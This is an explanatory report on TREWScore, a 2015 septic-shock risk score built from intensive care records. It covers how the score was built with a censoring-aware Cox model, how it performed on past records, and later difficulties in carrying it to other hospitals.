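# TREWScore: the 2015 early warning score for septic shock and the hospital system that followed

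## Septic shock and the limits of hospital screening in 2015

TREWScore is a risk score for septic shock, the most lethal stage of the body's reaction to an infection. Katharine Henry, David Hager, Peter Pronovost and Suchi Saria (2015), computer scientists and physicians at Johns Hopkins University, introduced it in *A targeted real-time early warning score (TREWScore) for septic shock*, published in Science Translational Medicine. A computer calculates the score from data an intensive care unit already stores in the electronic health record (EHR) and recalculates it as new values arrive. The EHR is the hospital's digital file of a patient's measurements, tests, notes, orders and diagnoses. No clinician had yet used the score at a bedside when the paper was published. On past records, it flagged 85% of the patients who later went into septic shock, a median of 28 hours before the shock began.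 In about two-thirds of those patients, the flag came before the infection had impaired any organ. The score also flagged about a third of the patients who never went into shock.

### From infection to septic shock

In 2015 doctors still staged sepsis much as a 1991 consensus conference had defined it. The first stage was the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), defined as at least two of four signs: a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C, a heart rate above 90 beats a minute, a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute, or a white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre. SIRS with a known or suspected infection was sepsis, and sepsis that impaired an organ was severe sepsis. *Septic Shock*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Shavdia, 2007), lists lactic acid in the blood, falling urine output and a sudden change in mental state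 among the signs of impairment. Septic shock was severe sepsis in which blood pressure stayed low despite adequate fluids.

What counted as "adequate" fluid was open to interpretation. Shavdia put the usual amount at 20 to 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight. Henry and colleagues needed a rule that a computer could apply to old records. They required a systolic pressure (the upper of the two blood pressure readings) below 90 mmHg for at least 30 minutes, in a patient who had received at least 20 millilitres of fluid per kilogram over the past 24 hours, or at least 1,200 millilitres in total. They acknowledged that most studies had required similar volumes over a shorter time.

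Six months after the paper appeared, a task force of 19 specialists revised the stages of sepsis in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016). The task force dropped "severe sepsis" as redundant and said it was misleading to describe a continuum from sepsis through severe sepsis to shock. Sepsis now meant life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection, which was roughly the old meaning of severe sepsis. The task force unanimously considered two SIRS criteria an unhelpful test. Many hospital patients who never develop an infection meet them, while one in eight patients admitted to intensive care in Australia and New Zealand with infection and new organ failure did not. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which issues the main treatment guidelines, abandoned the severe sepsis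 category in 2017, according to the review *Sepsis Definitions*.

In today's terms, a patient whom TREWScore flagged "before organ dysfunction" did not yet have sepsis. The definition of septic shock also changed. The 2016 criteria require both a raised blood lactate and a need for vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to keep blood pressure up, so the old and new definitions cover overlapping but different groups of patients.

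### Why hours seemed to matter

Severe sepsis and septic shock affected about 750,000 people a year in the United States and accounted for 20 to 30% of hospital deaths, according to figures cited by Henry and colleagues. To argue for early treatment, they also cite a 7.6% rise in mortality for every hour that treatment is delayed after blood pressure falls. That figure comes from *Duration of hypotension before initiation of effective antimicrobial therapy* (Kumar, Roberts and colleagues, 2006), although the reference number in the TREWScore paper points to a different study. Kumar's team reviewed the records of 2,731 adults with septic shock at ten hospitals in Canada and the United States. Of those who received an effective antimicrobial drug within an hour of the first low blood pressure reading, 79.9% survived. Over the next six hours, each additional hour of delay was associated with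 an average fall in survival of 7.6%. Half the patients waited six hours or more for an effective drug.

That is an association in old records. Nobody assigned the delays at random, and patients whose infection is slow to become apparent may differ in other ways from those whom doctors treat at once. *Management of sepsis and septic shock in the emergency department* describes a later analysis of 35,000 emergency patients with sepsis, which found that the odds of death were 1.09 times as high for each additional hour of delay (Kumar's team had found 1.12 in shock). A more basic limit is that Kumar's study measured delay from the drop in blood pressure, so it doesn't show what a patient might gain from treatment a day earlier.

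Trial evidence had meanwhile become less encouraging. In 2001 a single-centre trial tested early goal-directed therapy, a six-hour protocol in which staff monitor pressure and oxygen through a catheter in a central vein and adjust fluids, drugs and transfusions to meet set targets. Mortality was 30.5% under the protocol and 46.5% under standard care, according to the commentary *Management of septic shock*. Guidelines adopted the protocol, but three large trials in 2014 and 2015 found no benefit over usual care. In the Australasian-led trial, ARISE, 18.6% of patients died within 90 days under the protocol and 18.8% under usual care, as NEJM Journal Watch reported. Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues (2015) reported 29.5% and 29.2% for the English trial in *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock*. Rowan, Angus and colleagues (2017) later pooled 3,723 patients from all three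 trials in *Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock* and found mortality of 24.9% under the protocol and 25.4% under usual care.

These trials only slightly weaken the case for early warning, because they compared two ways of treating patients whom doctors had already found. In the English trial, every patient was on antimicrobial drugs before randomization. Henry and colleagues took up the interpretation that usual care had improved by adopting the useful parts of the protocol, early antibiotics and early fluids, and judged it "likely" that still earlier identification would help further. Levy (2014), in *Early goal-directed therapy*, doubted that the new trials were comparable with the 2001 one, because their patients differed in how ill they were and how much fluid they had already received. The benefit of treating someone many hours before shock remained a conjecture. According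 to the TREWScore paper, no one had studied it, partly because no one could reliably identify the patients.

### Severity scores and screening rules

Hospitals had two kinds of tool for finding such patients, and the older was the general severity score. One such score, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), gives points for abnormal breathing rate, heart rate, systolic pressure, temperature and level of consciousness. A high total means a patient is in danger of collapse. Hospitals used MEWS to screen for sepsis, although its designers did not build it for that purpose. It is a poor way to identify patients heading for septic shock in particular, because bleeding or heart failure can disturb the same five measurements.

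The other kind was an automated rule inside the EHR. The version Henry and colleagues chose for comparison flags patients with at least two SIRS criteria, a suspected infection, and either low blood pressure or high lactate, which builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. Hospitals needed something like this. In *Development, implementation, and impact of an automated early warning and response system*, Umscheid, Betesh and colleagues (2015) found from chart notes that staff at their hospital had recognized only 20% of the severe sepsis patients admitted through the emergency department.

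Judging any of these tools takes four measures, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients will develop septic shock, and that a tool sorts them like this:

| | Will develop shock | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 27 | 35 |
| Never flagged | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients developing the condition that the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients not developing it that the tool never flags, here 63 of 90, or 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who develop the condition, here 8 of 35, or 23%. This last figure matters most directly to a nurse answering alarms, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 will go into shock, the same tool would still catch 8 of them, but it would also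 flag 297 of the other 990, so fewer than 3 in 100 flags would be correct.

The fourth measure, the AUC, applies to tools that give each patient a number instead of a yes or no. Staff must choose a threshold above which the number counts as a flag, and lowering it catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold traces a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a patient who will develop shock has a higher score than one who will not. The example contains 900 such pairs (10 times 90), so an AUC of 0.8 would mean that the score ranks 720 of them correctly. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

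Two emergency department studies show how the rules performed in practice. Alsolamy, Al Salamah and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis*, ran an alert of this type over 49,838 patients in Riyadh. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 98%, but because only 0.4% of the patients had severe sepsis or septic shock, 772 of the 977 alerts were false and the positive predictive value was 21%. Nguyen, Mwakalindile and colleagues (2014), in *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department*, tested a rule in Alabama that required two SIRS criteria plus low blood pressure or raised lactate, without any check for infection. Of 795 patients who triggered it, 355 (44.7%) had sepsis; many of the others had injuries, heart trouble or stomach complaints. The team found no sepsis among 300 patients it reviewed who had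 not triggered the rule, but this is weak evidence that the rule catches every case. Their definition of sepsis included the criteria that set off the alert, so a patient who had not met those criteria could hardly count as a missed case.

Two months before the TREWScore paper, Makam (2015) reviewed automated sepsis alerts in the Journal of Hospital Medicine. Makam concluded that the alerts might improve the process of care but tended to have poor positive predictive value and did not reduce deaths or length of stay.

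Besides raising false alarms, the screening rules warned late. Adjusting their cut-offs could do little about this, because the rules relied on signs such as low blood pressure and high lactate, which appear when the circulation or the organs are already failing. In the staging of the time, an infected patient with these signs had reached severe sepsis, the last stage before shock. The most warning a rule could give was therefore the time between the first such sign and shock, and Henry and colleagues point out that organ dysfunction may come on suddenly and precede shock only briefly. If a patient's first abnormal sign is a drop in blood pressure, for example, staff respond to the alert by giving fluids, and if the pressure does not recover, the patient is in septic shock after a warning that lasted about as long as the fluids took to give. The Riyadh alert came a median of four hours before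 staff referred patients to intensive care, but this was the time before referral, not before shock, and the patients may have been in severe sepsis or shock throughout.

### Earlier attempts at prediction

Several groups had already tried to forecast shock instead of detecting it. Some used dense signals from bedside monitors, which hospitals do not routinely keep in the EHR. Others used ordinary records. Thiel and colleagues showed in 2010 that routine measurements could identify patients a few hours before septic shock, but Henry and colleagues report that the model's sensitivity was only 55%. In 2014, Ho and colleagues improved on earlier techniques by using statistical methods to fill in missing measurements, but they too tested predictions only a few hours ahead.

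Shavdia's thesis, the most interesting of these precursors, used MIMIC-II, a public database of de-identified intensive care records from a Boston hospital that Henry and colleagues would also use. Shavdia fitted logistic regression models (formulas that turn a weighted sum of measurements into a probability) to data from 107 high-risk sepsis patients, 39 of whom had suffered a crisis of low blood pressure. Shavdia then ran the best model through the records of 500 randomly chosen patients, as if in real time. It warned of 29 of the 35 episodes in which blood pressure stayed low despite fluids, on average almost ten hours ahead, with a positive predictive value of 70%.

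Shavdia had built a very similar model eight years before TREWScore, yet Hamilton, Strauss and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, call Henry's team the first to use machine learning and EHR data for a score that predicts septic shock hours before onset. Shavdia's thesis was weak evidence, though. A computer search had labelled the cases, and clinicians had not finished checking the labels. Henry and colleagues also objected to its size, counting just 26 patients whose blood pressure stayed low despite fluids. The thesis reported a larger number, but its model still used only a few dozen cases.

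In 2014 Henry and Saria, of the Johns Hopkins group, and three colleagues presented REWS, a "real-time early warning score for septic shock", as a conference abstract in Critical Care Medicine. The TREWScore paper acknowledges REWS as the prototype that inspired the later work.

Henry and colleagues wrote that no existing model could use only data routinely stored in the EHR to predict septic shock many hours before onset with both high sensitivity and high specificity. This was the main gap they set out to fill. They also criticized earlier models for being trained without accounting for how treatment can delay or prevent shock.

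## How TREWScore was built

TREWScore multiplies 27 measurements and indices by fixed weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk of septic shock. The right weights were hard to find because the patients in the old records had all received medical care, which may have changed who went into shock and when.

### Patients and labels

Henry and colleagues used records from MIMIC-II, the database that Shavdia had also used. They included patients aged 15 or over from the medical, surgical and cardiac intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2001 to 2007. Each record had to contain at least one reading each of heart rate, haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), blood urea nitrogen (BUN, a waste product cleared by the kidneys) and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a rating of consciousness from 3 to 15). This left 16,234 patients, whom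 the team randomly split into a development set for fitting the score and a validation set for testing it.

| | Development | Validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went into septic shock | 1,836 | 455 | 2,291 |
| No shock, no typical shock treatment | 11,178 | 2,556 | 13,734 |
| Treated as if for shock, but never went into it | 167 | 42 | 209 |
| Total | 13,181 | 3,053 | 16,234 |

The team turned the sepsis stages then in use into computer rules for deciding which patients had gone into shock and when. A patient counted as infected if the billing codes indicated an infection or a clinical note mentioned sepsis or septic shock. For sepsis, the patient also had to meet two SIRS criteria at the same time. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) used the same number of patients from the same database and based its rules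 on the same guideline. It lists nine signs of organ dysfunction, any one of which was enough for severe sepsis, including a lactate above 2, fewer than 100,000 platelets per microlitre of blood, and a creatinine (another waste product) above 2 milligrams per decilitre in someone without chronic kidney disease. A heart rate reading remained valid for two hours, and a temperature or white cell count for eight.

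Henry and colleagues used their rule for low blood pressure despite fluids to identify 2,291 cases of septic shock, 14.1% of the patients. Of the patients with septic shock, 39.3% died, which the team considered consistent with earlier reports.

The fluid threshold in that rule is 20 millilitres per kilogram or 1,200 millilitres in total over 24 hours. The two amounts are equal at a body weight of 60 kilograms, so the threshold is looser for anyone heavier, who can meet it with less than 20 millilitres per kilogram. For an 80-kilogram patient, 1,200 millilitres is 15 millilitres per kilogram, which a drip of 50 millilitres an hour would supply in a day.

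Such details can affect a model's measured accuracy as much as the choice of method. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compared several prediction methods under slightly different readings of the 2016 definition of sepsis. A Cox model, the type that underlies TREWScore, performed worst under every reading. But its AUC under one reading was higher than the best method's AUC under another, so if two teams had each tested one method under a different reading, the Cox model could have wrongly appeared better.

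### From 54 candidate features to 27

Henry and colleagues next turned each patient's record into a series of rows, one for each point in time, with the current value of every feature. A feature is any number calculated from the record that might help to predict shock. They supplied 54 candidates. Most were direct measurements such as systolic pressure, breathing rate and BUN. Others combined measurements, such as the ratio of BUN to creatinine and the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic pressure. The shock index rises when the heart speeds up or the pressure falls, so it can reveal a change that looks minor in either number alone. The candidates also included the SIRS criteria and both the total and individual organ scores from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), an established measure of how badly each organ system is failing.

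The fitting procedure kept 27 of the 54 features and gave the others no weight. The computer made this selection and set the weights, but people wrote the list of 54, and expert panels had devised some of the features that were kept, such as the SOFA components. The approach therefore differs less sharply from traditional scores than Henry suggested in *Great Innovative Idea*, a blog post published by Wright (2016). Henry contrasted it with traditional scores, for which a panel of experts picks a few measurements that staff can add up by hand, and has to start again for each new disease.

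Supplementary table S1 of the paper gives sample weights from one of the 100 models that make up the score. These weights are not a reliable ranking of danger signs because many of the features overlap. Systolic pressure, for instance, appears both on its own and in the shock index. When two features carry nearly the same information, a procedure like this one may keep either and drop the other, so a dropped feature may still be relevant to septic shock.

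### What treatment hides

If a patient with severe sepsis receives half a litre of fluid and never goes into shock, the record doesn't show whether the fluid prevented shock or the patient would never have developed it anyway. Henry and colleagues point out that earlier models counted such patients as negative cases.

This does harm when doctors reliably treat certain symptoms. Few patients with those symptoms go on to the bad outcome, so a model trained on their records rates the symptoms as low-risk. If staff come to rely on the model, they may stop giving these patients the treatment that had kept them safe. Saria's group had raised the problem in 2013, and Dyagilev and Saria demonstrated it with an invented disease they called SyntheticFlu. Half of the simulated patients deteriorated through a rising temperature and half through a rising white cell count, and either could kill. The researchers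 trained a logistic regression to predict death and measured how well it ranked new patients.

| Treatment in the training data | Treatment in the test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 |
| High temperature only | None | 0.769 |
| High temperature only | High white cell count only | 0.510 |

In the last two rows, each simulated patient with a severe fever in the training data had a 30% chance of treatment at every time step, which made fever look much safer than it was. In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

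For TREWScore, the sign that treatment might have hidden the natural outcome was a bolus (a rapid dose) of at least 500 millilitres of fluid in a patient with severe sepsis. What it hid depended on what happened next:

- *Right censoring after treatment* applies to patients who never went into shock. Without the fluid, shock might have begun at any time after the treatment, or never. There were 167 such patients in the development set and 42 in the validation set. The team used the 167 in fitting the score but left the 42 out of the accuracy figures, since nobody could say whether a flag on them was right.
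- *Interval censoring* applies to patients who went into shock in spite of the fluid. The treatment may have delayed the onset, so the untreated onset lies somewhere between the bolus and the observed shock. These patients are among the 2,291 positive cases.

The article doesn't separately report how many patients were interval-censored, but there were probably many. To be labeled as having septic shock, a patient must have received a substantial volume of fluid, and many will have received part of it as a bolus after severe sepsis began.

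### The Cox model

TREWScore is a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for data on how long something takes to happen. Its equation is:

λ(t | X) = λ₀(t) exp(Xβᵀ)

The left side is the hazard, the rate at which shock sets in at time t among patients who have not yet had it. Time is measured forward from each row, because Henry and colleagues labelled every row with the number of hours until shock. X is the row's feature values, β is the weights, one per feature, and Xβᵀ is the sum of each value times its weight. The exponential turns this sum, which can be negative, into a positive multiplier.

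The remaining term, λ₀(t), is the baseline hazard, which is the hazard for a patient whose sum is zero. It varies with time but is the same for everyone, so all differences between patients come from the multiplier. For example, if a feature has a weight of 0.5, each extra unit of it multiplies the hazard by e^0.5, or about 1.65, regardless of the time or the other features.

To find the weights, a Cox fit works through the onset times one by one. Take a row whose patient went into shock ten hours later. The fit compares this row with every row whose patient was still under observation and free of shock until that tenth hour, using the fraction

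exp(Xᵢβᵀ) / Σⱼ exp(Xⱼβᵀ)

where i is the row that ended in shock and j runs over the whole group, including i. The fraction is large when the weights give row i a much higher multiplier than the others. The best weights are those that make the product of all such fractions as large as possible.

Right-censored patients need no special handling in this scheme. If a patient received fluid six hours after a given row, that row stays in the comparison group for onset times of up to six hours and then drops out, without ever counting as a case of shock. Interval-censored patients are harder to handle because the fit needs an onset time for them, and nobody knows what it would have been.

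### A hundred completed datasets

Henry and colleagues filled in the unknown onset times by multiple imputation, which makes several complete versions of the data, each with different plausible values in the gaps. They estimated the baseline hazard from a subset of 400,000 rows and used it to draw a random onset time within each interval-censored row's interval. They repeated the draws to make 100 copies of the development set that differed only in these times. The expectation-maximization algorithm, another established method, would have needed much more computing.

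The team then fitted a separate Cox model to each copy with a lasso penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the weights' total absolute size from the measure of fit. A feature keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty on its weight, which is how the list of 54 shrank. The team chose a multiple of 0.01 by ten-fold cross-validation on the first copy. They divided the data into ten parts, fitted the model to nine, checked it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the check. They used the same multiple for the other 99 copies.

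An example shows how the steps fit together. All the numbers in it are invented. A patient with severe sepsis receives a fluid bolus at hour 20 and goes into shock at hour 30. In the row for hour 12, the observed distance to shock is 18 hours. Without the fluid, shock could have begun at any point from hour 20 to hour 30, so the distance might have been as short as 8 hours. Three of the 100 copies could look like this:

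| | Onset of shock | Hours from the hour-12 row |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | Hour 30 | 18 |
| Copy 1 | Hour 22 | 10 |
| Copy 2 | Hour 28 | 16 |
| Copy 3 | Hour 25 | 13 |

Imputation can move the onset of shock earlier but never later, so across the copies, the readings at hour 12 are closer to onset than in the raw record.

Now suppose that the model for copy 1 kept only three features: the shock index with a weight of 1.2, the ratio of BUN to creatinine with 0.02, and the Glasgow Coma Scale with −0.1 (negative because a higher rating is better). At hour 12 the patient has a heart rate of 110 and a systolic pressure of 100, which makes the shock index 1.1. The ratio is 25 and the coma rating 13. The sum is

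1.2 × 1.1 + 0.02 × 25 − 0.1 × 13 = 0.52

and the multiplier is e^0.52, or 1.68. A steadier patient with a shock index of 0.67, a ratio of 15 and a coma rating of 15 has a sum of −0.40 and a multiplier of 0.67. This model thus puts the hazard of the sicker patient at 2.5 times that of the steadier one. The models for copies 2 and 3 have slightly different weights and give the sicker patient multipliers of 1.75 and 1.63. The average of the three is 1.69.

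The real score averages 100 such results, and it is this average that the computer compares with the threshold for a flag.

### Doctors treat the patients who look sickest

A standard Cox fit assumes that patients who drop out of the comparison group have the same later risk as the remaining patients with the same feature values. This would be a safe assumption if patients were chosen at random to receive fluids. But doctors choose who receives them, often because of things that no feature captures, such as a change in skin colour or a nurse's unease.

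To illustrate the error with another invented example, imagine 100 patients with severe sepsis and identical recorded values. Doctors give fluids to the 20 who look worst, and none of them goes into shock, although 12 would have without treatment. Of the 80 untreated patients, 8 go into shock. The true untreated risk is therefore 20%. A model that counts the treated patients as negatives puts it at 8%. Fitting a Cox model in effect treats the 20 as if they would have fared like the other 80, which gives 8 in 80, or 10%. That is closer, but still only half the true risk.

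Henry and colleagues discuss censoring that is related to risk only in connection with measuring accuracy. They mention an established way to adjust the AUC for it, but say they used the ordinary AUC because researchers report it more often. They describe no such adjustment for the weights.

The imputed times have a similar weakness. Going by the paper's description, they are drawn from the baseline hazard, which doesn't depend on how ill the patient was. But if a doctor gave fluids because a patient seemed about to collapse, shock would probably have begun soon after that time without them, so times drawn from across the whole interval would tend to be too late.

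Right censoring could do little damage here. Even if all 167 treated patients in the development set would otherwise have gone into shock, the number of positive cases there would rise by only 9%. The narrow definition of treatment seems a bigger problem, because only a fluid bolus in a patient who already had severe sepsis counted as treatment that might hide the outcome. An early warning is supposed to find patients whose infections can be cleared up with prompt antibiotics before any organ fails. When that happened, the patient went into the data as an ordinary negative case, and the early signs of the infection went in as signs of low risk.

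Dyagilev and Saria tried to avoid the problem by not training on later outcomes. Their method learns from pairs of moments, from the same patient or different patients, that can be ranked by severity using a clinician's judgement or a guideline. The ranking holds whatever treatment followed. The method looks for a score that orders as many pairs as possible correctly and changes smoothly over time. In the SyntheticFlu test, where logistic regression did no better than chance, two versions of this score had AUCs of 0.978 and 0.996, though the researchers had generated the training pairs from their own rule for what made a patient sicker. For the intensive care records, they ranked the pairs by the guideline's stages of sepsis, which on average covered less than 40% of a patient's entries. A score trained this way depends on how the guideline defines severity, including its emphasis on failing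 organs, whereas TREWScore learns from any pattern that tends to precede shock.

Old records from a single hospital don't show well which approach is better, because doctors treat the patients in the training and test data in much the same way. Plain logistic regression also did well on SyntheticFlu as long as treatment habits stayed constant. On the intensive care records, Dyagilev and Saria trained a logistic regression that left out patients who had received a bolus without going into shock. It predicted shock within 48 hours with an AUC of 0.864, about the same as their scores, which ranged from 0.836 to 0.878. Henry and colleagues report no version of TREWScore without the 100 imputations, so it is unclear whether the imputations made the score more accurate.

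## What the test on past records showed and what it left out

To test the score, Henry and colleagues fixed its weights and ran it on the validation patients' records as if the data were arriving live. A patient who went into shock counted as caught if the score rose above the threshold at any time before onset, however briefly. The same rule applied to patients who never went into shock, so a single high reading in a two-week stay counted as a false positive.

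In the test, the AUC was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.85. It was 0.82 on the development patients, so the score was not simply overfitted to their records.

At the threshold the team used for its main results, sensitivity was 0.85 and specificity 0.67. The score flagged the patients it caught a median of 28.2 hours before septic shock (interquartile range 10.6 to 94.2). For 68.8% of them, the first flag also came before any organ dysfunction, by a median of 7.43 hours (interquartile range 2.53 to 25.4). Because the current definition of sepsis requires organ dysfunction, these last figures are roughly the warning the score gave of sepsis as now defined.

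### Comparison with the older tools

Henry and colleagues ran MEWS, the general severity score, on the same patients and found an AUC of 0.73 (0.71 to 0.76). MEWS includes a four-step rating of alertness that intensive care staff do not routinely record, so the team converted Glasgow Coma Scale scores into that rating.

The automated screening rule had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.64. At those rates, it caught about 50 fewer cases of shock among the validation patients than TREWScore did and raised about 77 more false alarms. TREWScore was the first to flag 60.9% of the patients who went into shock, and the rule was first for 21.8%. The two tied for 9.9%, and neither caught the remaining 7.5%. The rule therefore caught about half of the patients TREWScore missed, so a hospital that ran both would miss fewer cases but have more false alarms.

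In the paper, TREWScore identified 58.6% more patients before organ dysfunction than the rule did, a difference of 99 patients. This implies about 268 patients for TREWScore and 169 for the rule, or 59% and 37% of everyone who went into shock. The 169 is puzzling because the low blood pressure or high lactate that triggers the rule is itself a sign of organ dysfunction. Perhaps the team used different cut-offs or timing for the rule and for organ dysfunction, but the article does not explain this.

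### How often a flag was right

Henry and colleagues do not give a positive predictive value. The counts below were calculated for this report from their published rates.

| | Went into shock | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 387 | 843 | 1,230 |
| Never flagged | 68 | 1,713 | 1,781 |
| Total | 455 | 2,556 | 3,011 |

About 31% of the flagged patients went into shock (387 of 1,230), compared with 15% of all patients and 4% of those never flagged. A flagged patient's estimated risk was therefore about twice the average, but the score flagged 41% of the patients in intensive care. By the same calculation, 27% of the patients flagged by the screening rule went into shock.

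Shock was common in these records because every patient was in intensive care, but it is much rarer in a hospital as a whole. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found sepsis of any severity in only 3.3% of 31,951 emergency and inpatient stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. If 3% of patients went into shock and TREWScore kept the same sensitivity and specificity, then out of 1,000 patients it would flag about 25 of the 30 who went into shock and 320 of the 970 who did not. Only about 7% of the flagged patients would go into shock. This is also a rough calculation, because patients on ordinary wards are less ill and might cross the threshold less often.

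The accuracy figures leave out the 42 right-censored patients, whose treatment may have prevented shock. Many of them probably looked like patients on the way to shock, and in a working hospital nurses would see any flags on them too. But there are too few to change the figures much. If the score had flagged all 42, the positive predictive value would be between 30% (if none would have gone into shock untreated) and 34% (if all would have).

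All these figures are calculated per patient, but staff respond to alerts, and one patient can set off several. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two ways of measuring accuracy on version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool built into a widely used EHR. They first gave each patient a single score, using the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for the others. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a prediction within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Henry and colleagues report nothing comparable for TREWScore, so its accuracy per alert is unknown.

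### One hospital's records and its billing codes

Henry and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their study. They had measured only detection, and wanted a prospective study of whether the score would change doctors' decisions. All the records came from one hospital between 2001 and 2007, and the treatment of sepsis had probably changed since. They did not know how well the score would work in any one type of intensive care unit. They also listed the 24-hour window for counting fluids as a limit.

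The reliance on one hospital is more serious because patients were split at random into development and validation groups, so the test measured only how the score performs on more patients of the same kind. Holding back the most recent admissions for validation would have tested whether the score still worked after clinical practice had changed.

The team's other stated concern was billing codes, which define some of the score's features and also helped to decide which patients counted as infected. Henry and colleagues worried mainly about accuracy, since hospitals often fail to code severe sepsis and are more likely to code the worst cases. Timing is also a problem for a real-time score. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that hospitals finalize these codes only after discharge, and that the later MIMIC databases don't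 record when a diagnosis became known. A model that uses the codes on old records may therefore have information that no doctor had at the time. Ramadan and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from the codes alone with an AUC of 0.976. The codes for brain death and palliative care were among the most predictive.

TREWScore probably gained far less from its codes than that. A Dutch team that later tried to rebuild the score's features could use a registry of patients' existing illnesses in place of the codes. This suggests that most of the codes recorded long-standing conditions, which doctors often know about from earlier visits. A hospital running the score live would still need another source for this information.

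The infection codes also make it hard to date the start of sepsis, because a code shows that a patient had an infection at some point in the stay, but not when. If a patient had a fast heartbeat and rapid breathing after surgery on the first day and caught pneumonia on the fifth, the computer rules could date the start of sepsis to the first day.

### The attempt to move the score to Utrecht

*Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes the Dutch team's attempt to adopt the score at the University Medical Center Utrecht. The team looked for the 54 candidate features in its own intensive care records and found 38, seven of which needed their units of measurement converted. It would have had to construct another 14 from other data and extract one from written notes. It could not reproduce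 the last, the time since the first organ dysfunction, because the 2015 paper had not clearly defined when organ dysfunction began.

Patients' existing illnesses were among the available features, but a live score could not rely on having them at the start of a stay, because Dutch doctors have 24 hours after admission to enter them in the registry. For several laboratory tests, the team also could not tell exactly what the Boston hospital had measured, such as which form of bilirubin.

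The patients also differed. Niemantsverdriet and colleagues compared 18,013 intensive care stays in Utrecht with 53,330 in MIMIC-III, a later edition of the Boston database with records up to 2012.

| | Boston (MIMIC-III) | Utrecht |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 31.9% | 14.2% |
| Stays with mechanical ventilation | 48.3% | 86.3% |
| Median stay in intensive care | 2.2 days | 1.0 day |
| Deaths in hospital | 11.6% | 13.6% |
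| Median time from admission to first shock | 19.6 hours | 44.4 hours |

The team attributed part of the difference to the Dutch practice of reserving intensive care for more acutely ill patients. It also suspected that billing codes had overstated the amount of sepsis in Boston, since Utrecht staff assessed patients for sepsis every day.

Niemantsverdriet and colleagues concluded that the likely benefit did not justify the work, and decided not to validate the score or prepare it for use. Their article is evidence that TREWScore is hard to transfer to another hospital, but not that it performs badly elsewhere, because they never calculated its accuracy on Utrecht patients. Three of the nine authors worked for the company SkylineDx, and a fourth held a fellowship from Abbott Diagnostics.

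No other group appears to have published a test of the original score, with its original weights, at another hospital. Such a test is difficult because the 2015 paper prints sample weights for only one of the 100 models. Researchers have instead built new models on the same plan. Fagerström, Bång and colleagues (2019) came closest in *LiSep LSTM*. They kept the definition of shock and, as far as they could reconstruct them, the features, but replaced the Cox model with a neural network that reads a patient's measurements as a sequence. They trained it on MIMIC-III, and the AUC was again 0.83. The network made no allowance for censoring, so either TREWScore's elaborate treatment of censoring had added little to measured accuracy, or the more flexible model had made up for its absence.

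Seven years later, in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) tested this network with data from Amsterdam. On Amsterdam patients, a version trained there had an AUC of 0.89, while the version trained in Boston had an AUC of 0.77. The Amsterdam version had an AUC of 0.60 on Boston patients. One reason was that blood urea nitrogen, which TREWScore also uses, was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data but only 0.5% of the Boston data. These results are for a different model, but they make it unwise to assume that TREWScore would keep its AUC of 0.83 in a new hospital.

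### What the 28 hours measure

In the Utrecht comparison, half of the Boston patients with septic shock developed it within 19.6 hours of admission to intensive care, and only a quarter took longer than 45.7 hours. Henry and colleagues report a median lead time of 28.2 hours before onset, and more than 94.2 hours for a quarter of the patients they caught. A flag cannot come before the patient's record begins, so the two sets of figures can hardly describe the same onset times. The teams may have dated the onset of shock differently, which is a more likely explanation than the different years their databases cover or the slight differences in how they selected patients.

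Under the older definitions, patients can be classified as going in and out of septic shock so often that the choice of which spell counts as the onset can move the lead time by a day or more. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2019), another team at Johns Hopkins, applied old and new definitions to 15,930 Boston patients in *Data-driven discovery of a novel sepsis pre-shock state predicts impending septic shock*. Under the old ones, a patient's status changed an average of 17.2 times, and a spell of "septic shock" lasted two hours on average. Under the 2016 definitions, the averages were 1.5 changes per patient and 15.7 hours per spell.

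Liu and colleagues also refitted the 2015 paper's Cox approach using the 2016 definitions. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.82, but the median warning time fell to 6.1 hours. This was partly because the threshold was stricter, with a specificity of 0.82 instead of 0.67, and a score takes longer to reach a higher threshold.

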